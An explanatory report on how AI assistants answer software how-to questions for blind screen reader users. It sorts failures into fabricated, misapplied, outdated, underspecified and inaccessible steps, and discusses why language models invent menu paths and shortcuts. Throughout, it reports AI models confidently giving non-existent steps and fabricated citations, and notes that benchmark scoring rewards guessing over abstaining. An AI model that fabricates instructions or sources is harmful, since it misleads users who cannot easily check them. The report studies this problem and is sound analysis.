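# Invented steps, broken links and unreliable caveats in AI answers to software questions, and how blind users judge them

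## How blind people get help with software

Blind people operate computers and phones with a screen reader, software that speaks the interface aloud or sends it to a braille display. When they don't know how to do something, they turn to official documentation, forums where other blind users answer questions, and now AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. An AI assistant replies within seconds in ordinary language, but its instructions sometimes include a menu item or keyboard shortcut that doesn't exist.

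In *From Struggle to Success*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe AskEase, an assistant they built that runs inside the screen reader NVDA and answers questions about whatever program is open. Two of the researchers tested it with the display off, using only the keyboard and NVDA's speech. In one task, they tried to turn on "Do Not Track", a Chrome setting that asks websites not to track the user, and AskEase gave them menu paths that Chrome does not have and wrong keyboard shortcuts. AskEase ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and could draw on a collection of software manuals; the researchers attributed the error to gaps in that collection. A sighted user who opened the menu would have noticed at once that the item was missing, but someone listening has to go through the menu to find that out, and may still wonder whether it was the right menu.

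### What a screen reader user hears

The basic unit in NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide* is the object, which is a single button, checkbox, slider, list or piece of text. One object at a time has the focus, meaning it receives whatever the user types. Tab moves the focus to the next control and Shift+Tab moves it back. Alt moves it to the menu bar, and the arrow keys move through the menus. When an object gets the focus, NVDA reads out details such as its name, type, state and position. A user who tabs to the checkbox in a licence agreement hears something like "I agree, check box, not checked", and nothing about the rest of the window. Phones work much the same way, with a swipe to move to the next item and a double tap to activate it.

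NVDA has a command that reads out every control in the active window, but it reads them one after another and the user has to remember them. Chen and colleagues review earlier research that found that people who work this way have trouble forming an overall picture of an application. When a task fails, they often cannot tell whether what they wanted was unreadable, hard to reach or not there.

All of this depends on the developer having given each control a name that the screen reader can read out. A screen reader may announce an unlabelled icon button as just "button", or not at all. One of the 14 blind users interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had looked up reviews of a screen reader add-on on Reddit and found only praise, because her screen reader had not announced the "view more comments" button that led to the critical reviews. Labels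 can also be uninformative. In a scenario that Chen and colleagues describe, a student choosing a page number style in Word hears "page number 1", "page number 2" and "page number 3", with no hint of which one is left-aligned. Gustafson's *The WebAIM Million*, a comment on the 2026 edition of a yearly check of a million home pages, lists missing labels and empty buttons among the problems that dominate year after year.

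Speech also makes skimming hard. A sighted reader can dismiss an irrelevant search result or paragraph at a glance, but a listener has to hear enough of it to judge. Kodandaram and colleagues cite figures that blind users take 106 seconds to get through a page of search results, compared with 36 for sighted users, and that 13% of blind users go past the first page, compared with 43% of sighted users. The times come from a magazine article and the percentages from a blog post, so they are better evidence of the direction of the gap than of its size.

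Instead of skimming a page, screen reader users navigate by its structure. If the page's code marks headings, lists and links as such, rather than only styling them to look that way, the screen reader can jump between them. In NVDA's web mode, the H key moves to the next heading, L to the next list and K to the next link, and another command lists all the headings or links on the page. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports 1,780 responses from a self-selected group of screen reader users. To find information on a long page, 67.8% said they first move through the headings, and 9.7% said they first read through the page. Headings were the first choice of 72.1% of those who rated themselves advanced and 41.4% of those who rated themselves beginners.

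The same structure matters inside an AI assistant's own window. In *Chat GPT said heading?*, a June 2026 thread on the Apple users' forum AppleVis, Ozer (2026) complained that the heading before each ChatGPT reply had disappeared in the Safari browser. To find an answer, Ozer now had to search for the "Copy message" button and navigate from there. Another member worked around this by telling ChatGPT to put a heading at the start and end of every response, but had to keep reminding it.

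Each screen reader also has its own commands. JAWS, a commercial product for Windows, was the main desktop screen reader for 55.0% of WebAIM's respondents. NVDA, which is free, was the main one for 32.9%, and VoiceOver, which Apple builds into its devices, for 6.5%. On the desktop, 70.3% of respondents use more than one screen reader. An instruction therefore has to fit the program, its version and the screen reader, because a keystroke that works with one combination may do nothing, or do something else, with another.

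### The parts of a how-to answer

A how-to answer tells the user which actions to take, and in which order, to get something done. Technical writers have long had a standard structure for such answers. The standards body OASIS set one out in 2015 in version 1.3 of DITA, a format for technical documentation. A DITA task has places for what the user must know or do beforehand, the steps, warnings, the result of a step and of the whole task, and what to do if the result doesn't appear. The steps are the core, and each must contain a command, which is an instruction of no more than one sentence.

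NV Access' instructions for installing an NVDA add-on contain all the parts that matter here.

| Part | What it gives the user | Example from NV Access |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must be true before starting | The focus is on the add-on the user wants |
| Steps | The actions, in order | Press Enter to open the actions menu, then I for "Install" |
| Expected result | What should happen if the step worked | The status changes from "Available" to "Downloading" |
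| Caveat | The limits and dangers of the advice | NV Access does not vet add-ons, and they may have unrestricted access to information |
| Reference | Where to read more or check | The guide's section on ways to verify an add-on |

A caveat here means any statement that limits an answer. It may concern the versions the answer applies to, a precondition (such as "this works only if the add-on is already installed"), what the steps could damage, or how sure the source is.

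Knowing the expected result of a step matters more to a listener than to someone who can see the dialog open. OASIS recommends including step results to assure users that they are on track, but not after every step, because that quickly becomes tedious. NV Access describes results by what NVDA will speak. For example, the user should hear the name of the first add-on once the list has loaded, and silence or a different phrase is a sign that something has gone wrong.

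### Documentation and forums

Much official documentation is written for people who use a mouse and can see the screen. Kodandaram and colleagues cite Microsoft's help on tables in Word as an example. The instructions in Microsoft's *Insert a table* are to click a menu and "move the cursor over the grid" until it highlights the right number of rows and columns. This is an inaccessible step, meaning one that is correct but impossible to follow without sight.

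However, Microsoft also publishes a separate article for keyboard and speech, *Use a screen reader to insert a table in Word*, which it tested with JAWS, NVDA and its own screen reader, Narrator. A blind user has to know that this article exists or happen to find it in a search. Microsoft's guidance to its writers is also better than the general article suggests. In its style guide, Microsoft warns that "left", "right", "above" and "below" are not very useful to people who listen to a page, and asks writers to document keyboard shortcuts and avoid verbs such as "click". But when an article covers both mouse and keyboard methods, Microsoft wants the mouse method first, so a listener has to hear it before reaching the keyboard method.

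Screen reader makers write instructions for keyboard users. NV Access, for example, offers a user guide, a quick reference of commands, training modules and paid telephone support. But this material covers the screen reader more than the thousands of programs people use with it. For those programs, users often have only general tutorials. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study searched for help and found tutorials full of screenshots and mouse instructions. The participant said, "I have to translate these instructions into my own experience."

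Forums for blind users fill part of that gap. The best known are AppleVis, the mailing groups for JAWS and NVDA, and Reddit's r/Blind. The people who answer there use the same tools as the person asking, and they have often had the same problem. Some questions are too specific for any general manual to cover. In the NVDA group's thread *NVDA 2026.1 Released*, one person asked about Chrome's translation button, which they could no longer reach through the keyboard context menu. They did not know whether Chrome or NVDA had changed, and they now had to hunt for the button with NVDA's review cursor.

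Good replies are just as specific. In March 2026, in the AppleVis thread *Changes to ChatGPT on MacOS*, a member called Olivier asked how to make VoiceOver read text that changes on the screen. It was announcing that ChatGPT was "thinking" but then not reading the answer. Twenty-seven minutes later, another member posted numbered instructions, starting with the keys that open VoiceOver's settings and the name of the category to go to.

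Saha and colleagues, as summarised by Kodandaram and colleagues, studied 180 threads from a mailing list for blind people who produce audio with VoiceOver. Askers typically described the problem, what they had already tried and how their system was set up. Helpers supplied the standard terms, step-by-step directions and any missing context. In research by Albusays and colleagues on blind software developers, more than 60% of participants preferred asking in such forums to asking sighted colleagues, often because they did not want to seem less capable.

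Forums are slow to listen to. Participants interviewed by Kodandaram and colleagues estimated that listening through a thread of 20 posts takes 25 to 30 minutes. User names, dates and advertisements interrupt the reading. Replies often repeat earlier posts in full, and a listener may need to hear several lines before recognising the repetition. The browser's search command is of limited help because it also finds the word in every quotation, and 11 of the 14 participants described having to listen to the hits one after another. It also finds only the word the user typed, and one man never knew whether to try "setup", "install" or "config".

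Solutions are often scattered across a thread, and ten participants complained about this. One had followed a discussion of a JAWS script error where the first reply sounded like the fix. The next poster objected that it worked only on older versions, and someone else gave a different procedure for Windows 11. He had to listen to every follow-up to learn which advice applied to him. Eight participants copied steps into a separate document or a braille notetaker to keep them in one place.

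Some questions get no answer. In October 2025 the owner of a new MacBook Air wrote on Apple's general support forum, in *Voiceover restart settings don't exist in the new M4 MacBook Air* (2025), that "all descriptions" pointed to a command in VoiceOver's File menu that was not there. Nobody replied. The post does not mention AI, and directions to missing menu items are older than AI assistants and also have other causes.

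### Why AI assistants attracted blind users

An AI assistant removes several of these obstacles. The user asks one question and gets one answer, without opening several search results or waiting for a stranger to reply. The assistant can also rewrite instructions meant for a different reader. In November 2023, an AppleVis member pasted in directions for JAWS and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for VoiceOver on an iPhone. The member reported in *Using ChatGpT to convert JAWS training notes into VoiceOver training notes* (2023) that the result was not perfect but had taken 60 seconds. In the 2026 thread that Ozer started, Bruce Harrell wrote "I am amazed" and described getting specific keystrokes for moving through otherwise inaccessible parts of apps, including how many times to press an arrow key.

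That testimony comes from people who were pleased, but figures from a survey and two studies point the same way. In WebAIM's survey, 40.6% of respondents said they commonly use AI for guidance in performing an online task, the third most common use after two kinds of image description. Chen and colleagues had 12 blind participants do unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel with whatever help they normally used. Eight tried a chat assistant, three tried a search engine, and one had a coding agent do the work. All 14 of Kodandaram and colleagues' interviewees used AI assistants every day, while only five visited forums that often. The researchers had recruited people with experience of both, so this is weak evidence about blind users in general. It does suggest that people who know forums well and value them still find AI easier to turn to.

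Each of these assistants uses a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and that writes its answers by making such predictions. Unless the product also gives it documents or a view of the screen, the model does not look anything up, and it can produce a plausible menu path that does not exist. The common name for such output is "hallucination". Brandon, a member of the iPhone users' mailing list viphone, explained to another member in April 2024 that the model "will simply make up information it doesn't know", and "very confidently". The rest of this report uses the plainer word "fabricated" for anything a model made up, whether a step, a link or a source.

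## What goes wrong in AI answers to computer questions

Blind people run into several problems besides fabricated steps when they ask an AI assistant about a computer. Kodandaram and colleagues asked their 14 interviewees about AI assistants as well as forums. The interviewees' complaints ranged from menu items that did not exist to correct instructions that only a sighted person could follow. These problems have different causes, and a user has to deal with each differently.

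### Who took part in the interviews

The researchers interviewed each participant in person for 45 to 60 minutes. They asked what it was like to use AI tools for computer problems, what was difficult about the answers, and how the participant decided whether an answer was reliable. They also asked for examples of answers that had not helped, and encouraged participants to demonstrate the problems they described. The first author then read all 462 pages of transcripts line by line and labelled noteworthy remarks, and the team grouped the labels into themes.

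Participants were 33 to 73 years old, with an average age of 55. Ten mainly used JAWS and four mainly used VoiceOver. Twelve were familiar with ChatGPT and four with Gemini; two knew both. In the paper's table of participants, 11 rated themselves as intermediate screen reader users, two as experts and one as a beginner, although the researchers mention two beginners when they discuss the study's limits. Inexperience with screen readers therefore doesn't explain most of the trouble these people had. Beginners would probably find it even harder to tell a bad instruction from their own mistake.

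### What participants complained about

AI assistants directed participants to menu paths, buttons and settings that did not exist. One woman asked about braille shortcuts in Word and Excel and got detailed answers that included a shortcut she knew was not real. A man followed an assistant's steps for fixing a JAWS setting, and nothing happened. He went through them two or three times in case he had missed something, then concluded that the answer was wrong.

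Assistants had also given participants fabricated citations and links to tutorials. The guide titles, version numbers and web addresses were believable, so people opened the links, compared other sources and retraced their steps before deciding that the guide did not exist. This took time in addition to any they lost to errors in the instructions.

Other answers may have been correct but were of no use to someone who can't see the screen. Participants sometimes uploaded a screenshot instead of describing their problem, and the answers relied on what was visible in it. Answers sometimes relied on visual cues even when users said they were blind. In one example the researchers reproduce, a user told ChatGPT that they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly instructions for sharing a document in Excel. The reply included "click the green button". Phrases such as "navigate there" or "select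 that option" caused the same difficulty because they didn't name the control.

People also commonly complained about vague advice, such as "configure your settings" or "adjust the preferences accordingly". They had to ask again, sometimes repeatedly, to learn which setting to change and where to find it. Some answers contained only part of the solution, and people had to ask further questions to get the rest. One participant compared this to having to build the instructions himself.

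Even a complete answer could be hard to use because of its format. Five participants had asked for step-by-step instructions and got paragraphs. One woman described being told in a single sentence to open the settings, click accessibility and change an option. By the time she had done the first step, she had forgotten the rest and had to listen again. Four participants complained that the steps were buried in long answers, even after they had asked for short ones.

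The riskiest advice that participants complained about was generic, such as "restart", "update drivers" or "reset to defaults". They believed that assistants gave it when they had no specific answer, and found that it was sometimes outdated or changed from one query to the next. One man refuses to follow advice to reset a program because he could lose the settings he relies on, and getting his setup back is "a whole project". A sighted user may also lose some preferences in a reset, but a blind user may lose settings without which the program is hard to operate, which makes restoring them hard too.

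The researchers give a count for some of these complaints and not for others.

| Complaint | Participants, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Difficulty finding the wording that produces a useful answer | 11 |
| Limiting their use of AI tools after bad experiences | 9 |
| Having to describe their setup again in every chat | 7 |
| Material from earlier chats in a new answer | 6 |
| Paragraphs despite a request for separate steps | 5 |
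| Discouraging early experiences with confident but wrong instructions | 4 |
| Steps buried in long answers | 4 |
| Non-existent menus, buttons or settings, and fabricated references | No count |
| Visual directions | No count |
| Vague or incomplete instructions | No count |
| Generic or risky advice | No count |

This table counts the people who raised each problem, not how often the problem occurs, so someone who met it once counts as much as someone who meets it every day. The interviews also varied from person to person, so if six people mentioned material from earlier chats, the other eight may have seen it too but talked about something else. Because the interviewers asked for examples of unhelpful answers, they heard more about failures than about questions an assistant had answered well.

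The nine people who had limited their use of AI tools still used them every day, so they presumably avoided certain kinds of question or used the tools less than they otherwise would have.

The researchers recorded the interviews but kept no logs of participants' chats and did not have everyone use the same version of the same model. Some of the failures, particularly those four people remembered from their early experiences, may come from models that have since been replaced. The interviews are good evidence that experienced screen reader users run into these failures and lose time to them, but they don't show what share of answers is wrong or whether ChatGPT makes more mistakes than Gemini.

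### When an answer is for the wrong device

Six participants noticed that an assistant, usually ChatGPT, seemed to bring material from an earlier conversation into a new one. One man asked about JAWS and found VoiceOver steps among the instructions. At first he thought he was missing something and went through the menus repeatedly. Then he remembered an older chat about his iPhone and concluded that the assistant had blended the two.

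Kodandaram and colleagues call this "context leakage". They write that models such as ChatGPT "are not expected to retain prior sessions", and treat the blending as an occasional malfunction. But they later mention ChatGPT's Memory feature, which keeps information from previous conversations so that users don't have to repeat it. When Memory is switched on, ChatGPT is meant to carry details from one chat to the next, and the mistake is applying a fact about the user's phone to a question about their PC.

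Memory is therefore a plausible explanation for at least some of the six reports, but the researchers do not say which participants had it turned on. One of the three sources they cite for leakage is a post on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT remembers across sessions, yes it does", which would fit Memory as well as it fits leakage.

The mixing can also happen without any earlier chat. One woman said that if she forgot to mention Windows, she got instructions for a Mac. A model that has learned from text about many screen readers could give VoiceOver steps to a JAWS user in the same way. The man with the iPhone inferred his explanation afterwards, from having once asked about VoiceOver. It isn't clear which assistant he was using. The table of participants lists only Gemini for him, but the words the researchers inserted in another of his quotations refer to ChatGPT. Checking his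 explanation would require the text of both chats and the memory settings at the time.

Seven participants had the opposite complaint, that the assistant remembered too little. They had to begin each chat by stating their screen reader and its version, their operating system and their browser. One of them, the man who got the VoiceOver steps, said he was tired before he reached his question. Assistants can store such details, but participants found this hard to set up without technical knowledge, and one woman believed her version did not offer it.

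Both complaints make sense if some people had a memory feature working and others did not. But better memory alone would not be enough, because many blind people use more than one screen reader. A stored note that someone uses VoiceOver may be right for their phone and wrong for their office computer, so the assistant also has to identify which device the question is about.

### Telling the failures apart

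"Hallucination" is too broad a term for sorting these problems. Kodandaram and colleagues apply it to answers written as paragraphs when the user had asked for steps, though such answers may contain nothing invented. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), a study of people using AI assistants for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, uses it for information that is somewhat relevant to the question but inaccurate for the user's task. By that definition, correct instructions for the wrong version of a program would also be hallucinations.

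The following terms are narrower.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated step | It names a control, menu path, setting or shortcut that exists in no version of the software | A braille shortcut that no version of Word has |
| Misapplied step | It is right for another version, platform or screen reader but wrong for the user's | Mac instructions for someone on Windows |
| Outdated step | A misapplied step that was right for an earlier version | A path to a setting that an update has moved |
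| Underspecified step | It does not identify the control to use or the change to make | "Adjust the preferences accordingly" |
| Incomplete answer | It leaves out a necessary step or precondition | Commands for an add-on, with no mention that the user must install it first |
| Inaccessible step | It is correct but impossible to follow without sight | "Click the green button" |

Of these, only a fabricated step is wrong for everyone. Whether a step is misapplied or outdated depends on the user's setup, which must be known to classify the step. For example, an old menu path is still correct for someone who never installed the update.

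Underspecified steps and incomplete answers are easy to confuse. When a step is underspecified, the user knows there is something to do but not where or how to do it. An incomplete answer is missing something between the steps or before the first one, so the user may be able to follow every instruction and still not get the result. Incomplete answers are harder to notice because each step seems to work.

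Many key combinations do something, so a shortcut counts as existing only if, in some version of the program, it has the effect described in the answer. If an answer gives Control+Shift+K for a command and those keys do something unrelated in every version, the step is fabricated.

Similarly, an answer may place a real setting under the wrong menu, so that only the path is fabricated. The user can still search for the setting by name, which would be a waste of time if the assistant had made up the name as well.

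Some bad advice falls outside the table. Advice to restart the computer may be ineffective, but it isn't fabricated, because restarting is a real action that anyone can carry out. Advice to reset a program may solve the problem but omit the caveat that the reset will also erase the user's settings. An answer that gives a paragraph when the user asked for numbered steps is badly presented, though its instructions may all be right.

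The same step can also fail for different reasons, and a blind user may be unable to tell which one applies. An instruction to click a green button is inaccessible if the green button exists, misapplied if the button is blue in the user's version, and fabricated if no version has such a button. A user who hears a button's name but not its colour doesn't know what to search for.

### A VoiceOver command for a JAWS user

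Suppose someone asks how to do something in JAWS and gets a command that works only in VoiceOver. The step is fabricated by one definition, because no version of JAWS has the command, but misapplied by the other, because the command is right for another screen reader.

When an answer about JAWS gives a VoiceOver command, it is more useful to call the command misapplied than invented, provided that it does in VoiceOver what the answer promised for JAWS. The user may be able to get the answer corrected by saying which screen reader they use, or by telling the assistant that these look like Mac commands. If the command doesn't exist in any screen reader, more detail about the user's setup won't make it work.

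This classification describes the instruction, not how the model arrived at it. A model could make up a JAWS command that happens to match a real one in VoiceOver, and nobody could tell from the answer alone that it was made up. A command counts as misapplied only if the real command it matches is for the same task. Otherwise almost any invented keystroke would count, because some program is likely to use it for something.

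A user who presses the keys may not be able to tell whether a shortcut was invented or belongs to another screen reader. A participant in Kodandaram and colleagues' study described being told to use a shortcut that his screen reader did not have, and then having to work out whether it was meant for JAWS "or something else". Either kind of error may produce silence. A shortcut from another screen reader can also trigger an unwanted action if the keys have a different function in the user's own.

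### A button that exists but has no label

A harder case is the "view more comments" button on Reddit, which one participant's screen reader had failed to announce. If an assistant told her to activate it, the step would not be fabricated, because the button exists and the instruction gives its visible name. The wording wouldn't refer to colour or position either, but she still couldn't follow it.

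This step is therefore inaccessible, but the fault is in the website, not the answer. An assistant can fix "click the green button" by giving the button's name or a keystroke. When the button is unlabelled, the assistant can only suggest another route, if there is one, or warn her that she may not hear the name. To do that, it would have to know how the page behaves with her screen reader, not just how it looks.

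She cannot tell this correct instruction from a fabricated one. So when blind users report that an assistant sent them to a button that did not exist, the button may not exist in any version of the software, may exist only in a different version, or may have been on the screen without a label.

The same uncertainty applies to the interviews. Kodandaram and colleagues report "non-existent" menu paths, buttons and settings based on what participants told them, and don't describe checking the software for them. Some of the reports are more convincing than others. The woman who asked about braille shortcuts already knew the subject, but the man whose JAWS steps did nothing could say only that they had failed on his computer. At least some of the reports probably involve fabrication, since Chen and colleagues encountered it when they tested their own assistant in Chrome. But the interviews aren't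 enough to separate fabricated steps from the other two possibilities, so even a count of the complaints would not have shown how many steps were invented.

### The Zigzag option in PowerPoint

A sighted user, or a researcher, can make the same mistake. One of the 16 participants in Khurana and colleagues' study wanted to animate a shape in PowerPoint so that it would rotate from the top of the slide to the lower middle and come back up, "almost like a zigzag". The participant asked a version of ChatGPT that ran on the model GPT-4 and had no access to PowerPoint's documentation. The reply was to open the Animations tab, go to Add Animation, choose More Motion Paths, scroll down to the zigzag option and click OK. (A motion path is a line along which an object travels during an animation.)

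The participant could not find the Zigzag option, which Khurana and colleagues write "did not even exist in the software application". They present the AI's answer as evidence of hallucination.

PowerPoint does have a zigzag path, at least in some versions. Microsoft's *Add a motion path animation effect* directs users to the Animations tab, then Add Animation, then More Motion Paths at the bottom of the gallery if they don't see the path they want. The article does not list every path, but Indezine, a PowerPoint tutorial site, describes the window that opens in PowerPoint 2016. The window divides the paths into three groups, and Zigzag is in "Lines_Curves", with arcs, spirals and waves.

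Some other versions of PowerPoint don't let users add motion paths. Microsoft's *Animation effects available in PowerPoint for the web* lists 37 effects, of which 17 bring an object onto the slide, six emphasise it and 14 remove it. None is a motion path. The list describes the current web edition, which may differ from the one available during the study. According to Indezine, PowerPoint 2004 and 2008 for Mac could play motion paths in a finished presentation, but users could not add them.

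The web edition can also play effects that someone applied in the desktop program, so a person could watch a shape zigzag across a slide and find no command to add that motion. Whether the feature "exists" in that edition depends on whether the question is about playing the effect or adding it.

We still don't know which version the participant had. Khurana and colleagues describe the tasks as being in "Microsoft PowerPoint", and people took part remotely while sharing their screens, so they may not all have had the same version. If this participant was using an edition without motion paths, the step was wrong for that edition. If the participant had a desktop version like PowerPoint 2016, the step was correct and the participant overlooked the option, which is easy to do in a long list that requires scrolling. Either way, the model did not invent the option.

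Another participant suspected the same of an answer they had received, and complained that the instructions were not for the version they were using. Six of the 16 participants had theories of this kind. Such a theory can be an excuse for a bad answer, but in the Zigzag case it fits the documentation better than the researchers' explanation.

The answer may still have been poor. It was probably incomplete, because the participant wanted the shape to rotate and the steps that Khurana and colleagues reproduce cover only the path. A ready-made zigzag may also not have matched the movement the participant had in mind, although the last step explained how to adjust the path. More importantly, the answer left out which versions of PowerPoint it applied to. A short caveat about versions might have saved the participant the search.

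The Zigzag example doesn't undo the study's wider findings, because Khurana and colleagues judged the assistants' answers against the steps that each task required. An option that a user doesn't have doesn't help with the task, whatever its origin. They also write that the assistant without documentation often referred to features that did not exist. Some of those features may have been invented, but given the Zigzag example, the claim needs checking against other versions of the software before anyone uses it as a measure of fabrication.

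To call a step fabricated, a tester has to show that it exists in no version of the program, which is much harder than failing to find it in one. For a program with desktop, web, Mac and mobile editions and frequent updates, a complete check may be impossible. The tester can at least record the version, platform and date, and check the vendor's documentation for other editions. If that search finds nothing, the tester can accurately report the step as "not found in any version checked", but a test on a single installation supports only "did not work here".

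An assistant that names nothing specific will rarely be caught in a fabrication, but its answers may not be useful. In *Motion path animation*, posted on Microsoft's support site in January, Theriot (2026) asked why motion paths were missing when the only available animations were "entry, emphasis and exit". Theriot did not name the program, but those are the three kinds of effect in PowerPoint for the web. An AI-generated answer appeared seven seconds after the question. It suggested that the software or version might not support motion paths, described what "many animation tools" and "some frameworks" can do, and recommended checking the documentation and any available updates.

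Little in that answer is false, and it includes the likely explanation, that Theriot's version didn't have the feature. But it lacks necessary detail throughout. It contains no question about which program or edition Theriot was using, and it doesn't mention that desktop PowerPoint has motion paths and the web edition does not. Someone who followed the advice would have looked for an update, when the feature was probably in another edition of the same program.

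## Why language models invent steps

A fabricated step usually looks like a real one, with a believable menu name or a shortcut that uses ordinary keys. Five causes make such steps likely, and several can contribute to the same answer. Some of these causes also produce misapplied and inaccessible steps.

| Cause | Software example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible names are easy to produce | Control+C for centring text in Word | Proved for a simplified kind of fact; inferred for menus |
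| Training text mixes versions | A path that combines old and new Mac settings | Measured in programming; inferred for menus |
| Little text covers screen readers | "Click" in an answer for a JAWS user | Inferred, with support from experiments on other questions |
| The question assumes that a feature exists | Turning on a setting that Firefox no longer has | Shown by experiments on general and health questions |
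| Guessing scores better than admitting ignorance | Naming a menu instead of saying "I don't know" | The arithmetic is certain; the effect on training is only partly tested |

None of the experiments used questions from screen reader users, so applying the results to them always involves some inference.

### Menu names follow patterns

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers.

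Pretraining works well for anything that follows a pattern, but badly for isolated facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays to explain this. A model can easily learn what a date looks like, but it can't infer a particular person's birthday from the rest of the text. If it hasn't learned that birthday, it can still produce a date in the right format.

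Some details of software follow patterns, while others have to be learned individually. In Word for Windows, Control+L aligns text to the left and Control+R aligns it to the right. Someone who knew only those two shortcuts might guess that Control+C centres text, but Control+C copies it and Control+E centres it. Similarly, privacy settings are often under a heading such as "Privacy" or "Security", so a model can put together a believable menu path to a setting whose real location it never learned.

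Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing an answer with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. The judging test is half valid answers and half randomly chosen wrong ones. Any language model can take it, because a model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the researchers count an answer as "judged valid" if its probability is above a cut-off. They then show that

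error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − two corrections

The formula's corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well. In that case, by the formula, a model that misjudges 10% of menu paths will get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once estimates how much the model has not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear over and over.

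Vempala, one of the researchers, described the work as "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper. An updated version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between one-off facts and errors. The birthday result treats each correct answer as a random choice, but designers don't place menu items at random, so a guess about a menu is probably right more often than a guess about a birthday.

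Repetition doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Publication titles tend to appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model could likewise get a menu path wrong even if hundreds of tutorials repeat it.

### Old versions stay in the training text

In 2022, Apple renamed the Mac's System Preferences app to System Settings, and its "Security & Privacy" section to "Privacy & Security". An answer that gives the old path to someone with a new Mac is outdated. An answer that combines the new app name with the old section name is fabricated, because no version of the software has that path, although both halves come from real instructions. A screen reader user who moves on as soon as the first word doesn't match the answer may skip the right section.

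Researchers have studied this problem mainly in programming. Programs use one another's functions through an interface called an API, and developers mark a function as deprecated when they want people to stop using it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the API calls GPT-3.5 wrote were deprecated. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the figure is weak evidence about current assistants. But the paper also compares eight methods of making models forget deprecated functions, so the problem did not end with GPT-3.5.

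Old code also stays in use. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites research by McDonnell and colleagues in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated API uses. The public code that models learn from therefore contains plenty of old usage alongside the new. Outdated tutorials and forum posts probably linger too, since few people go back to correct them after an update. If the update came after the model's training, the model may have learned only the old version.

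The comparison with programming is limited because a deprecated function often still works, and code that fails usually produces an error message. Someone who follows an old menu path gets no error message and has to work out that the item has moved.

Kalai and colleagues' proof about pretraining doesn't cover most of these errors. Their definition of an error excludes cases where nothing in the question or the answer shows that anything is wrong. In their example, a person asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Many misapplied steps are like this because the user didn't mention a version.

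### Screen reader instructions are rare

Most people who write about software use a mouse, so instructions for JAWS, NVDA or VoiceOver are presumably a tiny part of the training text. This is a guess based on what people publish rather than a count.

If this explanation is right, a model has seen each screen reader command less often than the common mouse instructions, and is more likely to fill a gap with something similar. The commands are easy to mix up. JAWS lists a page's headings with Insert+F6 and its links with Insert+F7. NVDA shows both in one list, opened with Insert+F7. An assistant that tells an NVDA user to press Insert+F6 for headings has given them the JAWS command.

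A model may also give mouse instructions when it could have given better ones. This may have happened with "click the green button" in the example from Kodandaram and colleagues, since ChatGPT had been told that the user was blind.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether a common association can override a condition stated in the question. In one example, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, the usual choice for such a short distance, although the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

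In another test, models had to choose between two similar scientists after reading a fact that ruled one of them out. Many of the wrong choices involved facts that the models got right when asked about them separately. So a model may give mouse instructions by default even when it can give the keyboard method.

The study by Hu and colleagues supports this explanation by analogy. They designed the questions to mislead, and they took the tempting associations in the everyday ones from a database of how people connect words, not from the models' training text. A direct test would be to ask models the same how-to questions with and without a mention of a screen reader, then ask them separately for the keyboard commands.

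### Questions about features that don't exist

Someone who asks "How do I turn on Do Not Track in Firefox?" assumes that Firefox has that setting. Mozilla removed it in version 135, so anyone with that version or a newer one needs to hear that it's gone. But the usual reply to a question in this form is a list of steps, and the details come from old tutorials.

Researchers call this a false premise, or a false presupposition. Models have become better at spotting simple ones. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle questions that earlier models got wrong, so its own questions are subtler and require the model to connect several facts. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that accept images still struggled with false premises, and that targeted training improved their results significantly.

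The wording of the question may matter too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) describes an earlier study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. For software, asking "Is there a setting for this?" may therefore be safer than asking "Where is the setting for this?", which assumes the setting exists, though the study didn't test that.

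False premises about software are often nearly true. Firefox used to have the setting, and PowerPoint does have motion paths, but not in the web edition. To catch the mistake, a model has to connect the feature with the right edition or version, so these questions are more like the subtle kind than the simple kind.

Making models quicker to doubt a question's premise can worsen their answers. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports, in the words of its title, that "weak presupposition verification degrades general QA performance". An assistant that wrongly says a feature doesn't exist could badly mislead a blind user, because someone who has already failed to find a control has good reason to believe it isn't there.

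### Why guessing pays

A model that hasn't learned where a setting is could say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that models abstain too rarely because benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing. Like a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a model scores highest by answering every question.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right menu. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining always gets 0. Even with a 1% chance of being right, the model would score higher on average by guessing.

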